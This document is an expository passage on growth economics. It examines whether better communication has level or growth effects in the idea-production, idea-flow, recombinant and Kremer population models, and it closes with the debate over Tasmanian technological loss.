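The result is sensitive to φ. Jones calculates how long growth takes to fall halfway from 2% back to its long-run rate of 1%. The next table shows his figures alongside the eventual gain in technology from the same doubling of δ.

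| 1−φ | Years until half of the extra growth is gone | Eventual gain in technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 203 | 32-fold |
| 1 | 41 | 2-fold |
| 3 | 14 | 26% |
| 5 | 8 | 15% |

When φ is close to 1, the difference between Romer's and Jones's models hardly matters for a forecast of the next hundred years. If a boost to growth took two centuries to fade by half, people now alive would experience it much like a permanent growth effect, even though in the long run it would be only a level effect.

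The lowest value in the table, 0.2, is an estimate for computer chips, the technology on which Kurzweil based his model. But chip density grew by about 35% a year rather than 1%, so engineers used up the easier improvements much sooner. Jones's formula with a long-run rate of 35% gives a half-life of only about six years. The eventual gain is still 32-fold, but this equals only ten years of progress at that rate.

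The gain from better communication is also limited because access, κ, cannot exceed 1. If κ is now 0.2, perfect communication would multiply δ by at most five, even generously assuming that research efficiency is proportional to access. In Romer's model, that would permanently raise the growth rate fivefold. In Jones's, with 1−φ at 3, technology would end up 71% higher than otherwise, a large one-time gain equal to about 54 years of growth at 1%.

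### Communication that keeps improving

Networks have rarely improved in a single jump. If δ grows steadily at rate g, the top of the fraction grows at λn + g, and the long-run growth rate becomes

(λn + g) / (1−φ)

This extension, like the others below, is derived from the standard model. With λn at 3%, 1−φ at 3 and g at 1.5%, technology grows at 1.5% instead of 1%. The extra half point lasts as long as communication keeps improving at rate g. If the improvement comes entirely from access, and κ starts at 0.25, κ reaches 1 after about 92 years. Growth then gradually falls back toward 1%, covering half the distance in 17 years. Technology ends up 59% higher than it would have been without the improvement, the same long-run gain as if δ had quadrupled at once.

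So a level effect can be large and long-lasting, as Jones stresses in his account of American growth since the 1950s. Income per person rose by about 2% a year. He attributes roughly 0.5 percentage points of this to rising education, 0.2 to a larger share of people in work, 0.3 to better use of talent and other resources, and 0.7 to a rising share of workers in research. These four sources all have limits, so in his model none can sustain growth forever. Only population growth can, and it contributed just 0.3 points.

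Communication does not appear in this list, but its effect may be included in the 0.7 points for research intensity. Jones did not measure those points directly. He took the growth he attributed to ideas, subtracted the part due to a growing labour force, and assigned the rest to research intensity. If better networks made researchers more efficient, their contribution is in that remainder. On his assumptions, that contribution would be at most 0.7 points, and probably much less, because other work by Jones finds that the number of researchers grew considerably faster than the population.

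### When new ideas improve communication

None of the cases so far, apart from Romer's model with a growing number of researchers, makes the growth rate keep rising. That would require a feedback. The printing press, the telegraph and the search engine are ideas themselves, and a larger stock of ideas might continually improve the means of sharing them. A simple way to represent this is to let research efficiency depend on the stock:

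δ = δ0·A^ψ

Here δ0 is a constant and ψ is the strength of the communication feedback. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ0 R^λ A^(φ+ψ)

With a constant number of researchers, the stock of ideas A grows at a rate proportional to A^(φ+ψ−1). If φ+ψ is below 1, the growth rate falls as the stock increases. If φ+ψ is 1, growth is exponential, at a constant rate. If φ+ψ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and the stock reaches infinity in the model after 1/((φ+ψ−1)·g0) years, where g0 is the initial growth rate.

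| φ+ψ | Growth rate now | After 50 years | After 75 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 4% | 8% | Infinite |

A growing number of researchers lowers the bar slightly. Growth then accelerates even when φ+ψ is exactly 1, and below 1 it settles at λn/(1−φ−ψ). A feedback too weak for acceleration would thus still have a growth effect. With φ at −2 and λn at 3%, a ψ of 1 would raise long-run growth from 1% to 1.5%. (The number of researchers may itself respond to new ideas, through larger populations or automated research, which would be a separate feedback.)

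How strong ψ must be depends on φ. If φ is −2, constant exponential growth with a constant number of researchers needs a ψ of 3, and hyperbolic growth needs more. Every doubling of the stock of ideas would then have to make researchers eight times as efficient through better communication alone, which is hard to imagine at all. If φ is 0.5, exponential growth needs a ψ of only 0.5. Each doubling would then have to raise efficiency by 41%, which is easy to imagine for a few decades.

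Neither could last if the gain comes from access. Suppose again that κ starts at 0.2, so δ can rise at most fivefold. With ψ at 3, δ reaches that limit once the stock of ideas has grown by 71%. With ψ at 0.5, it reaches the limit once the stock has grown 25-fold. In practice the feedback would weaken earlier, because κ becomes harder to raise as it nears 1. Once researchers can use every existing idea, more ideas cannot improve their access, and ψ is zero.

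The ceiling also prevents a singularity in the hyperbolic case. With φ = −2, ψ = 4 and initial growth of 1%, the formula without a ceiling reaches infinity after 100 years. But efficiency reaches its fivefold limit after 33 years, when the stock is only 50% larger and the growth rate has risen from 1% to 1.5%. After that, the growth rate falls if the number of researchers stays constant. Communication feedback could produce a singularity only if the gain in efficiency had no such ceiling, and faster transmission of the same knowledge does not provide such a gain.

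Jones makes a similar objection to a model by Lucas in which each person's human capital grows exponentially without limit. The model requires that a child whose parents have twice as much human capital learn twice as much from every hour of schooling, and Jones sees essentially no evidence for this.

### An access share that shrinks

So far κ has been constant or risen, but overload could make it fall. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018) model this in *Finding Needles in Haystacks* by giving φ a different meaning. A researcher can reach A^φ of the A ideas in the stock, with φ between 0 and 1, so the access share is A^(φ−1) and declines as knowledge accumulates. If φ is 0.5, a researcher can reach 100 of 10,000 ideas, or 1%, but only 1,000 of a million, or 0.1%.

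They expect search engines, and AI tools that predict which papers a researcher will need, to raise φ. Since φ appears in Jones's growth formula, better search would then raise long-run growth, although the access share would still decline. With λn at 1%, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 would lift long-run growth from 2% to 2.5%. A technology that only raised the number of discoveries from a given amount of accessible knowledge would multiply the equation by a constant and raise growth only temporarily.

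The effect of search on growth depends on whether it slows the decline in the access share or only raises the share once. A search engine that always finds twice as many relevant papers as a library catalogue would double κ at every size of the stock, which is a level effect. For a growth effect, its advantage over the catalogue has to keep widening as the literature grows. That is plausible, since a catalogue becomes less useful as the number of papers increases, but Agrawal and colleagues assume this widening rather than measure it.

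Their interpretation also fits poorly with a φ of −2, which would mean that each researcher can reach fewer ideas in absolute terms whenever somebody makes a discovery. A negative φ makes more sense as the sum of an access effect and a stronger fishing-out effect, for example 0.5 and −2.5. Raising the access effect to 0.6 would then change φ from −2 to −1.9. With λn at 3%, long-run growth would rise permanently from 1% to 1.03%, an increase too small to detect in national statistics.

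### Duplicated research

Communication could also raise λ by reducing duplication. Because λ is in the formula for long-run growth, this looks like a growth effect even in Jones's model. If the number of researchers grows at 4% a year and 1−φ is 3, raising λ from 0.75 to 0.9 lifts long-run growth from 1% to 1.2%. Removing all duplication would raise λ to 1 and long-run growth to 1.33%.

But a network can reduce duplication without changing λ. Suppose that 40% of research repeats other work, and a database of current projects cuts this to 20%. Useful research rises from 60% of the total to 80%, a one-off increase of a third in δ, and technology ends up 10% higher. Raising λ is harder because it requires duplication to worsen more slowly as the research community grows. A database might have that effect if it worked as well for ten million researchers as for one million.

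The model also permits λ above 1, which would mean that researchers make each other more productive. If the value of a research network rose with the square of its membership, as in Metcalfe's rule, λ would be 2. Long-run growth would then be 2n/(1−φ), which is higher but still constant. Kurzweil gets acceleration by using knowledge in place of the number of users. With the number of users, growth does not accelerate unless that number grows faster than exponentially.

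### The Schumpeterian reply

Several economists accepted Jones's evidence but not his conclusion that research efficiency has no lasting effect on growth. Their models are called Schumpeterian after Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new products displace old ones. Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* (1995) is an early example. A larger market makes innovation more profitable and attracts more research, but growth in the rich countries stagnated or declined after World War II even as research increased. In Schumpeterian models, this happens because a larger economy also has more products and spreads its researchers among them.

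If 10,000 researchers work on 100 products, each product has 100 researchers. When the population doubles, 20,000 researchers work on 200 products, and each product still has 100. In this class of models, φ is 1 within each product line, so the growth rate of a product's technology is proportional to the number of people working on it. Doubling the population therefore leaves the growth rate unchanged.

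This restores Romer's answer about communication without the unwanted acceleration in his model. If a better network makes every research team twice as efficient, each product improves twice as fast, permanently. Whether better networks have a growth effect therefore depends partly on what happens inside a product line.

Jones's 1998 comparison shows how much the reply depends on exact values. The number of products must grow in strict proportion to the population. If it grows more slowly, research per product increases and growth accelerates, as in Romer's model. If it grows faster, research per product dwindles toward zero, and long-run growth depends on population growth again. φ must also still be 1 within each product line. Jones later pointed to studies of single crops, chips and firms which found that improvements were getting harder to make in these cases too. This is strong evidence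 against the reply, which assumes that ideas do not get harder to find within each line.

Better communication also weakens the reply by letting product lines learn from each other. Suppose there are 1,000 products with 100 researchers each, and each line can use 1% of the results from all the others. Each line then benefits from the equivalent of 1,099 researchers' work instead of 100. If the economy doubles to 2,000 products, the figure rises to 2,099, and growth nearly doubles too. Sharing even 1% of results therefore brings back the acceleration that the models were meant to remove.

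A defender could answer that each product is closely related to a fixed number of others, say ten, however many products there are. Pump makers learn from compressor makers but gain nothing from a new breakfast cereal. The growth rate would then stay constant, and a network that let the makers of each product learn from twenty related products instead of ten would raise it permanently. This is a coherent argument that communication can raise the growth rate, but it still requires φ to be 1 within each group of related products.

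## Models in which ideas spread by meetings or are recombined

The idea production function puts all knowledge in one pool and leaves out how researchers acquire it. Two other families of growth models start with how people acquire ideas. In idea-flow models, knowledge exists only in particular people, and others acquire it by meeting them. In recombinant models, researchers make new ideas by combining old ones, so it matters which ideas reach the same person. In some of these models, communication has a much stronger effect on growth than in Jones's, usually because of what they assume about the supply of better ideas.

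### Growth from meetings alone

Lucas (2008), in *Ideas and Growth*, assumes that all knowledge is in some individual's head. He attributes modern growth mainly to the millions of educated people who spend their careers exchanging ideas and solving problems, rather than to a few geniuses or a specialised research sector. In the simplest version of the model, each person has a productivity z, the amount they can produce in a year. People meet at random, at a rate of α meetings a year. When two people meet, the less productive one copies the other's method, so both leave with the higher productivity.

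Let F be the share of people whose productivity is below some level z. A person leaves this group only by meeting someone above z, and a random contact is above z with probability 1−F. The group therefore shrinks according to the equation that Buera and Lucas (2019), in *Idea Flows and Economic Growth*, use:

∂F/∂t = −αF(1−F)

In the solution, the ratio of people above any level z to people below it, (1−F)/F, grows at the constant rate α. An infection spreads through a population in the same way.

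How fast average productivity grows depends on how many highly productive people there are to learn from. The standard assumption is a Pareto upper tail, in which the share of people with productivity above a high level z is proportional to z^(−1/θ), so a larger θ means more people with very high productivity. If θ is 0.5, the share falls with the square of z, so one person in 1,000 might have productivity above 32 and one in 10,000 above 100.

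Now let α be 0.04, or one useful meeting every 25 years. The share of people above any very high level grows at 4% a year and so multiplies by ten in 58 years. By then one person in 1,000 is above 100, where the same fraction used to be above 32. The level that the top thousandth exceeds has roughly tripled in 58 years, which is 2% a year. In general,

growth rate = αθ

Doubling the meeting rate to 0.08 permanently doubles growth to 4%. Nobody in this economy does research, and the population is constant. In Jones's model, growth would eventually stop under those conditions.

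Lucas also considers what happens when people retire or die and take their knowledge with them. Newcomers start with no knowledge and must learn from those still working. Growth then requires α multiplied by the average working life to exceed 1. If lives are "too short or too dull", in Lucas's words, knowledge disappears faster than it spreads. When people leave work at random after 40 years on average, the growth rate in the example falls from 2% to 0.75%. Doubling the meeting rate then more than triples growth, to 2.75%. With an average working life of 25 years, growth at the lower meeting rate would be zero. Books make this condition less strict, but Lucas doubts that storing knowledge in books and machines can by itself sustain growth.

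Alvarez, Buera and Lucas (2013), in *Idea Flows, Economic Growth, and Trade*, apply the model to countries. Producers learn from whoever sells in their home market, so imports expose them to better foreign methods. The common growth rate is θ times the sum of all the countries' meeting rates. The cost of trade does not affect this rate as long as trade is possible, because long-run growth depends on the most productive foreign firms, whose advantage is so large that they export however high the cost. Cheaper trade replaces mediocre domestic producers, which raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. If communication works in the same way, the first connection between two regions could change their growth rates, while later improvements would change only their income levels.

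### The supply of better ideas

Copying cannot create a method that nobody has, so the initial distribution of productivity must already contain every level the economy will ever reach. The formula αθ gives endless growth only because a Pareto tail has no upper end, which means that someone is always more productive, however productive people become. Buera and Lucas write that growth requires "enough arbitrarily good ideas to be learned".

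Suppose instead that there is a best method, which one person in 10,000 uses. With α at 0.04, half the population has adopted it after 230 years and 99% after 345 years, and growth then ends. Doubling the meeting rate shortens these times to 115 and 173 years. The economy finishes at the same level either way, so better communication makes people richer only in the meantime. Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that an initial distribution with an upper limit produces no steady growth path. They also construct one with so many outstanding producers that the growth rate rises without bound. The same equation for meetings can therefore produce stagnation, steady growth or acceleration, and which one occurs depends on a part of the distribution that nobody can observe.

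New discoveries do not necessarily sustain growth, even when communication is perfect. Buera and Lucas report an example, suggested by Charles Jones, in which a fixed number of people draw new ideas from an unchanging Pareto distribution and everyone hears of each discovery at once. The growth rate after t years is θ/t. With θ at 0.5, it is 5% in year 10 and 0.5% in year 100. Growth slows because, at this value of θ, each doubling of the best productivity takes four times as many draws as the last, while the fixed population makes draws at a constant rate.

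Buera and Lucas also describe a version that keeps growing with a finite population. People's productivity changes a little at random each year, perhaps because they experiment, and others copy the lucky ones. Growth is then σ√(2α), where σ measures the size of the random changes and α is the meeting rate. A σ of about 7% a year and an α of 0.04 give 2% growth. Doubling the meeting rate raises this to 2.8%, so more communication still raises the growth rate, but by less than in the earlier version. This version assumes that the random changes are proportional to current productivity, so a 7% improvement is as easy to find by chance in an advanced economy as in a primitive one. Romer made the same assumption when he set φ to 1.

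### New ideas that build on other people's

Buera and Oberfield (2020), in *The Global Diffusion of Ideas*, combine copying with invention. When a producer has a new idea, its productivity is

original part × (insight)^β

where the insight is the productivity of some other producer's method, and β, between 0 and 1, measures how much the insight contributes. At β = 0, inventors gain nothing from each other. At β = 0.5, an insight from a method four times as productive leads, on average, to an idea twice as productive. As β approaches 1, the model approaches pure diffusion.

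For any β below 1, good insights are harder to improve on, and steady growth requires new ideas to arrive ever faster. If their arrival rate grows at rate γ, long-run growth is

γθ/(1−β)

with θ defined as before. (Buera and Oberfield use θ for its inverse.) The arrival rate itself does not appear in the formula, only its growth rate. A network that doubles the number of useful encounters once, and leaves γ unchanged, therefore has a level effect. With β and θ both at 0.5, income ends up twice as high as it would have been. With β at 0.8, it ends up almost six times as high.

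This is the Jones model in another form, with (1−β)/θ in place of 1−φ. The derivation from individual encounters shows what might determine φ. Reliance on other people's insights raises it, and a scarcity of outstanding ideas lowers it. The derivation also shows that the result αθ is fragile, because communication has a permanent growth effect if β is exactly 1 but only a level effect if β is 0.99, although the transition would then last for generations.

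The level effects can still be large. Buera and Oberfield fitted a fuller version of their model to trade and productivity data from 1962 to 2000. It accounted for more than a third of productivity growth in China, South Korea and Taiwan. In their preferred calibration, the gains from trade were more than twice as large as in a model without the spread of ideas. The model assumes that learning follows trade, so these figures do not establish that it does.

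The quality of contacts matters here as well as their number. Cheaper trade with a low-wage country can displace imports from a more advanced one, so domestic producers see fewer of the best methods. Similarly, easier access to mediocre ideas can draw people away from good ideas that are harder to get.

### The shape of the network

Most people learn from a fairly stable set of friends and colleagues, not from the random meetings that some models assume for convenience. As a result, two societies with the same number of connections can spread ideas at very different speeds.

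If 1,000 people form a circle and each is in touch with the two nearest neighbours on either side, an idea that moves one link at a time reaches 4 people in the first step and 4 more in each later step, because most of each person's contacts already know each other. After five steps 20 people have heard it, and reaching everyone takes 250 steps. If each person instead has four contacts who have no other acquaintances in common, the idea reaches 4 people, then 12 more, then 36 more, and 484 in total after five steps. Both networks have the same number of links, so counting telephone lines or messages would not distinguish them.

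The economists Alessandra Fogli and Laura Veldkamp studied whether such differences affect national growth. Germs, like ideas, spread through human contact, so a close-knit network that slows ideas also protects its members from epidemics, and it may persist where disease is common. In *Germs, Social Networks and Growth* (2012), Fogli and Veldkamp reported that an increase of one standard deviation in their index of network diffusion speed was associated with annual output growth half a percentage point higher, both in their model and in the data. In the published version, *Germs, Social Networks, and Growth* (2021), countries with fast-spreading networks are still much richer, but when they use the model to isolate the effect of changing the network, it can be positive, negative or zero. The raw correlation between connection and income is therefore a poor guide to the effect of adding a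 connection.

### Combining old ideas

In the models so far, a meeting leads one person to adopt or improve on another's method. A meeting can also produce something neither person had. The printing press, for instance, combined movable type, paper and ink with a wine press.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. Connecting two separate groups can therefore more than double the number of pairs available to them. If each group has 10 ideas that the other lacks, each can form 45 pairs, or 90 in total. Once they share their ideas, they can form 190. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a combinatorial model to explain the Industrial Revolution. In the model, people combine and modify existing goods by the same process for at least 200,000 years, and a very long period of slow change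 is certain to end in an explosion. In their account, the takeoff needs no new cause at the time it happens, so its timing alone would not show that a new means of communication set it off.

If combinations kept multiplying progress in this way, growth should have kept accelerating. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, argues that people's ability to turn abundant potential ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth. Suppose that researchers can test 5,000 pairs of ideas a year. With 100 ideas, they can test every pair within a year, and another society's ideas would give them useful work to do. With 1,000 ideas, testing the existing pairs would take a century, and extra ideas would only add to the backlog. On this view, communication speeds progress most when ideas are scarce. Once ideas are abundant, it helps mainly by letting researchers skip tests that others have done and by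 directing them to the most promising pairs.

Agrawal and colleagues build both of these stages into their model. If 10,000 ideas exist and their access exponent φ is 0.5, a researcher can reach 100 ideas, which can form 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of any size. If φ is 0.6, the researcher can reach 251 ideas, which can form about 10^75 combinations. How much the extra combinations add to discovery depends on how well researchers can search them. If discoveries rise only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, a researcher's output is proportional to the number of ideas within reach, and the model reduces to Jones's equation.

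But if discoveries rise with any fixed positive power of the number of combinations, however small, growth eventually accelerates without limit. With a power of 0.01, the factor 2^100 becomes 2. It rises to about 1,000 when the stock of ideas has grown to a million and a researcher reaches 1,000 of them, and to 2^100, or about 10^30, at 100 million ideas. Agrawal and colleagues rule this out by assuming that growing complexity eventually makes every search method fail, so that the power falls to zero. They find this assumption appealing because unbounded growth would break the model and any actual economy. That explains their modelling choice but isn't evidence about how hard the search is. They suggest that AI able to predict which combinations will work might raise the power for a time, and call this a possible route to an "economic singularity".

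Networks that help researchers form teams also matter in the model only while researchers can exploit the extra combinations that come from pooling their ideas. Two researchers with 100 different ideas each can together explore 2^200 combinations, but if discoveries are proportional to the number of ideas available to them, the pair discovers only as much as the two would separately.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) shows that growth can stay steady even if the number of possible combinations explodes and researchers evaluate all of them. He treats ideas as recipes that either include or omit each ingredient, so 20 ingredients make about a million recipes and 40 make about a trillion. Most are useless. Jones assumes that recipe quality follows a distribution with a thin upper tail, such as the exponential or normal, in which outstanding recipes are extremely rare.

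After researchers have tried K recipes, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1 in K. If the distribution of recipe quality has an exponential tail, each doubling of K therefore adds the same amount to the quality of the best recipe. Each new ingredient doubles K, so the best recipe's quality rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. Going from a million recipes to a trillion only doubles that quality. If researchers evaluate 1% more ingredients every year, productivity grows 1% a year.

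In Jones's full model, an equation like the idea production function governs the number of ingredients. Research efficiency again does not affect the long-run growth rate, so a better network has only a level effect. The outcome does depend on the tail of the quality distribution, however. If quality has a lognormal distribution, whose tail is somewhat thicker, the growth rate doubles whenever the number of ingredients quadruples, so growth accelerates.

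Economists have seldom observed recombination directly. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, did so for anti-allergic drugs by breaking each molecule into its functional groups, the standard chemical units that determine its properties. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs combined groups from earlier drugs in new ways, and 13% introduced a new group. In 44% of new drugs, the firm used for the first time at least one group that another firm had pioneered. When Teng removed recombination from a model fitted to these data, growth fell by 80% at first and to zero in the long run, because new groups become ever harder to find. The 44% figure measures how much firms in this market depend on each other's discoveries. But these firms patent their molecules, and the figure does not measure how much less they would have borrowed if news had travelled more slowly.

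### Access is not absorption

Researchers who can get the entire literature online still have to read it. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth models) called this problem the burden of knowledge in 2009. As knowledge accumulates, researchers need to learn more before they can add to it. If a career lasts 40 years and the training needed to reach the frontier rises from 5 years to 10, the years left for research fall from 35 to 30, a loss of one seventh. Researchers can avoid the longer training by specialising, but then a project that used to need one person needs two.

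Better communication relieves only part of this burden. A search engine can help researchers choose what to read, but they still need time to master it. Agrawal and colleagues let their access exponent cover both what researchers know and what they could look up, which is reasonable for a fact such as a melting point but less so for a technique that takes two years to master. Researchers' reading time also does not grow as fast as the literature. Agrawal and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of scientific papers grows by 8 to 9% a year, doubling every eight or nine years.

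Agrawal and colleagues cite the rising age at which people receive doctorates and the growth of research teams as evidence for the burden of knowledge. Larger teams are ambiguous evidence, because cheaper communication would also produce them even if nobody had more to learn. Later doctorates are harder to explain by better networks, though competition for academic jobs could contribute. If the burden is the main reason for larger teams, some of the benefit of communication has gone into offsetting it, and research productivity might have fallen further without e-mail and file sharing.

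### Telling the models apart

Lucas proposes to estimate θ from differences in individual earnings and then set α to 0.02/θ. This gives American growth of 2% by construction, so an idea-flow model's ability to reproduce observed growth is not evidence for it. A test would need a separate measure of how often people learn from one another, such as records of visits, letters or citations, and would check whether growth was higher where that measure times θ was higher. In the shared-stock models, growth does not depend on differences in productivity between people in this way.

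Tracking leaders and laggards separately after a new connection opens would also help distinguish these models. In any finite population, the most productive person learns nothing by copying. If ideas only spread through meetings, the laggards should catch up while the frontier moves no faster. If better access makes research itself more efficient, as in the shared-stock models, leading inventors should also produce more that is new to the world. Recombinant models predict, more specifically, that the additional inventions should join elements that only one side had used with elements that only the other had used. The effect should be largest where the two sides' ideas overlapped least. Teng's method could detect such combinations in drugs, and patent classes might work for other technologies.

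Jones uses patent counts to test whether inventors draw ideas from a distribution with a thick or a thin tail. If the tail is Pareto, each success improves on the previous best by a similar percentage, so a constant number of successes a year sustains steady growth. If the tail is thin, the typical improvement is small, and steady growth requires a rising number of successes. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits the Pareto tail. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Changes in patent law explain part of the rise, but the number of breakthrough patents, identified from their text, also grew more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Jones concludes that the evidence favours thin tails, though he acknowledges that all these measures are imperfect. He leaves open whether combinations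 and thin tails could also replace the Pareto assumption in the idea-flow models.

The models differ most in how long faster growth lasts. If a network doubles growth from 1% to 2%, the gain is permanent in the pure idea-flow model but fades in Jones's. With 1−φ at 3, however, the two predicted growth rates differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point after five years, which would be hard to detect in a short study.

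## Population, isolation and growth over the very long run

A difference in growth that is too small to detect over five years might show up over ten thousand. Patent counts and productivity figures don't exist for most of that time, so economists use estimates of population. They assume that until about 1800 better techniques mainly increased the population, because most people lived close to subsistence.

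### More people, more ideas

Kremer's model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, so a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions. In terms of the idea production function, everybody is a researcher and both exponents are 1, so the growth rate of technology is δP, where P is population.

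Technology in turn limits population. If land earns a third of all income and its area is fixed, output is A·P^(2/3), and income per head is A/P^(1/3). Whenever income rises above subsistence, population grows until income falls back, which keeps P proportional to A³. Population then grows three times as fast as technology:

growth rate of population = 3δP

More people have more ideas, and more ideas feed more people. Because the growth rate rises in proportion to population, growth is hyperbolic.

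Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. The population growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for every additional billion people, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. Under this relationship, going from 100 million people to 200 million takes about 950 years, the next doubling takes 480 and the one after that 240. All later doublings together take another 240 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite population.

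In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated a similar curve to an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to David Roodman's analysis for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Kremer's fuller model allows for this decline, since people with high incomes tend to have fewer children.

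The equation has no term for communication, but it assumes every invention eventually reaches everybody. Suppose the same population were split into ten equal regions that never exchanged ideas. Each region would have a tenth of the inventors, so its technology would grow a tenth as fast, and the first doubling would take 9,500 years instead of 950. Kremer justifies using world totals on the grounds that fire, iron tools and domesticated dogs had time to spread over such long periods. He adds that a small country such as Belgium can use inventions from elsewhere, even if they take a very long time to arrive.

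Delays in the spread of ideas matter more when growth is faster. When population doubled once in a thousand years, an invention that took 500 years to cross a continent was still fairly new when it arrived. With a doubling every 40 years, the same invention would arrive after a dozen doublings, and each region would in effect depend on its own inventors. The model can fit both periods only if ideas spread faster in the later one. Faster communication may therefore have been necessary for growth to keep accelerating, even if it did not start the acceleration.

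The exponents may also include an effect of communication. With land's share at a third, Kremer's data imply only that λ − (1−φ)/3 is about 1. Setting λ and φ both to 1 satisfies this, but so do other pairs. Kremer calculates that a λ of 1.2 and a φ of 0.4 would fit both the historical record and modern growth. With a λ of 1.2, doubling the population raises each person's output of ideas by 15%. If φ were −2, λ would have to be 2, and doubling the population would double each person's output. Better contact between inventors could explain such a gain. The economist Simon Kuznets, whom Kremer cites, thought that larger populations allow both more intensive intellectual contact and more specialisation, and population figures cannot separate the two effects.

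### Regions cut off by the sea

Two series that both rise over time may be unrelated, so Kremer also looked for places with different populations and no contact. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions. If people started with similar techniques and at similar densities, the larger regions had more inventors and should have had more advanced technology by 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

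| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | The most advanced of the five |
| The Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | Hunting and gathering, without those tools |
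| Flinders Island | Under 0.01 | None | 0 | The last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after isolation |

The regions' technological ranking matches their ranking by area exactly. Kremer calculates that if the two were unrelated, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order one time in 24, and all five regions one time in 120.

Those odds are less impressive than they look, because area brings other advantages. A large landmass has more climates and more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would favour the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference. Population density also fits the model less well than technology does. Tasmania may have been more densely populated than mainland Australia, though Kremer points out that more than half of the mainland is desert. When he adjusted the model to reproduce the density of Eurasia and Africa, it predicted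 only a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. The adjustment also required population to raise growth about six times as strongly as in his world data. Five regions are too few to tell whether unusual geography or a wrong equation caused these errors.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of isolation from those of a small population. Tasmanians could learn from few inventors both because their island was small and because the sea had cut it off. Kremer's remarks on Britain separate the two slightly better. After the sea cut Britain off around 5500 BC, it fell behind the continent, although its own population need not have fallen. Renewed contact brought farming about 4000 BC and metalworking about 2300 BC, but both arrived with immigrants who already had the skills, so the case is weak evidence about what letters or books alone could have done.

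### The Tasmanian dispute

In Kremer's basic model, isolation slows invention but never causes a society to lose technology it already has. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that isolation did cause such losses in Tasmania. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians 200 km away had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago.

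Henrich explains the loss with a model of imperfect copying. Every learner tries to imitate the most skilled person in the group. A typical learner falls short by an amount a, but results vary, with a spread b, and occasionally somebody does better than the person they copied. A larger group has more of these lucky exceptions, and the next generation copies the best of them. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

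change in skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

A skill declines if the number of learners, N, is below e^(a/b − 0.577). The ratio a/b is higher for skills that are harder to copy. Keeping a skill takes about 620 learners at a ratio of 7 and about 1,670 at a ratio of 8. Henrich estimates N at 800 for Tasmania, starting from a population of 4,000 and leaving out children, older people and, for each skill, the sex that did not practise it. With 800 learners, Tasmanians would have kept the easier skill and gradually lost the harder one. If contact with the mainland had previously raised N to 4,000, both skills would have been improving.

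N is the number of people who can learn from one another, so contact with neighbours raises it even without births. This makes Henrich's model more useful than Kremer's for studying communication. But because N appears as a logarithm, the benefit of extra contact soon diminishes. For the harder skill, with b equal to 1, average skill rises per generation by 0.9 units with 4,000 learners, 7.8 with 4 million and 14.7 with 4 billion. In Kremer's model, each thousandfold increase would multiply the growth rate by a thousand. Henrich's mechanism could therefore explain why tiny isolated groups lose skills without implying that connecting large populations produces runaway growth.

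Some archaeologists had suggested that the missing tools were of no use in Tasmania's cold maritime climate. Henrich replied that the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar climate and hunted similar animals, yet used bows, nets, barbed spears and durable canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island groups at the time of European contact. Earlier tests of the link between population size and technology had used peoples on continents, without data on how much contact they had with their neighbours. As the science writer Matt Ridley describes the scoring, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one unit, while a crab trap with 16 working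 parts counted as 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Mark Collard and colleagues later found a similar relationship among farmers and herders in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), even after allowing for the risk of food shortages.

The anthropologist Dwight Read re-examined data from Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) and rejected the link. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that he pointed to small populations that maintained highly complex technologies. The main rival explanation is that people build more elaborate tools where missing a catch is riskiest. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) reports that all the data on hunter-gatherers support this explanation, and objects that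 Henrich's model needs implausibly high levels of skill.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticized both the evidence and the model. They argue that bone points are the only artifacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points are made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. If a shortage of good teachers had caused the loss, Tasmanians should have stopped making canoes before they stopped making bone points.

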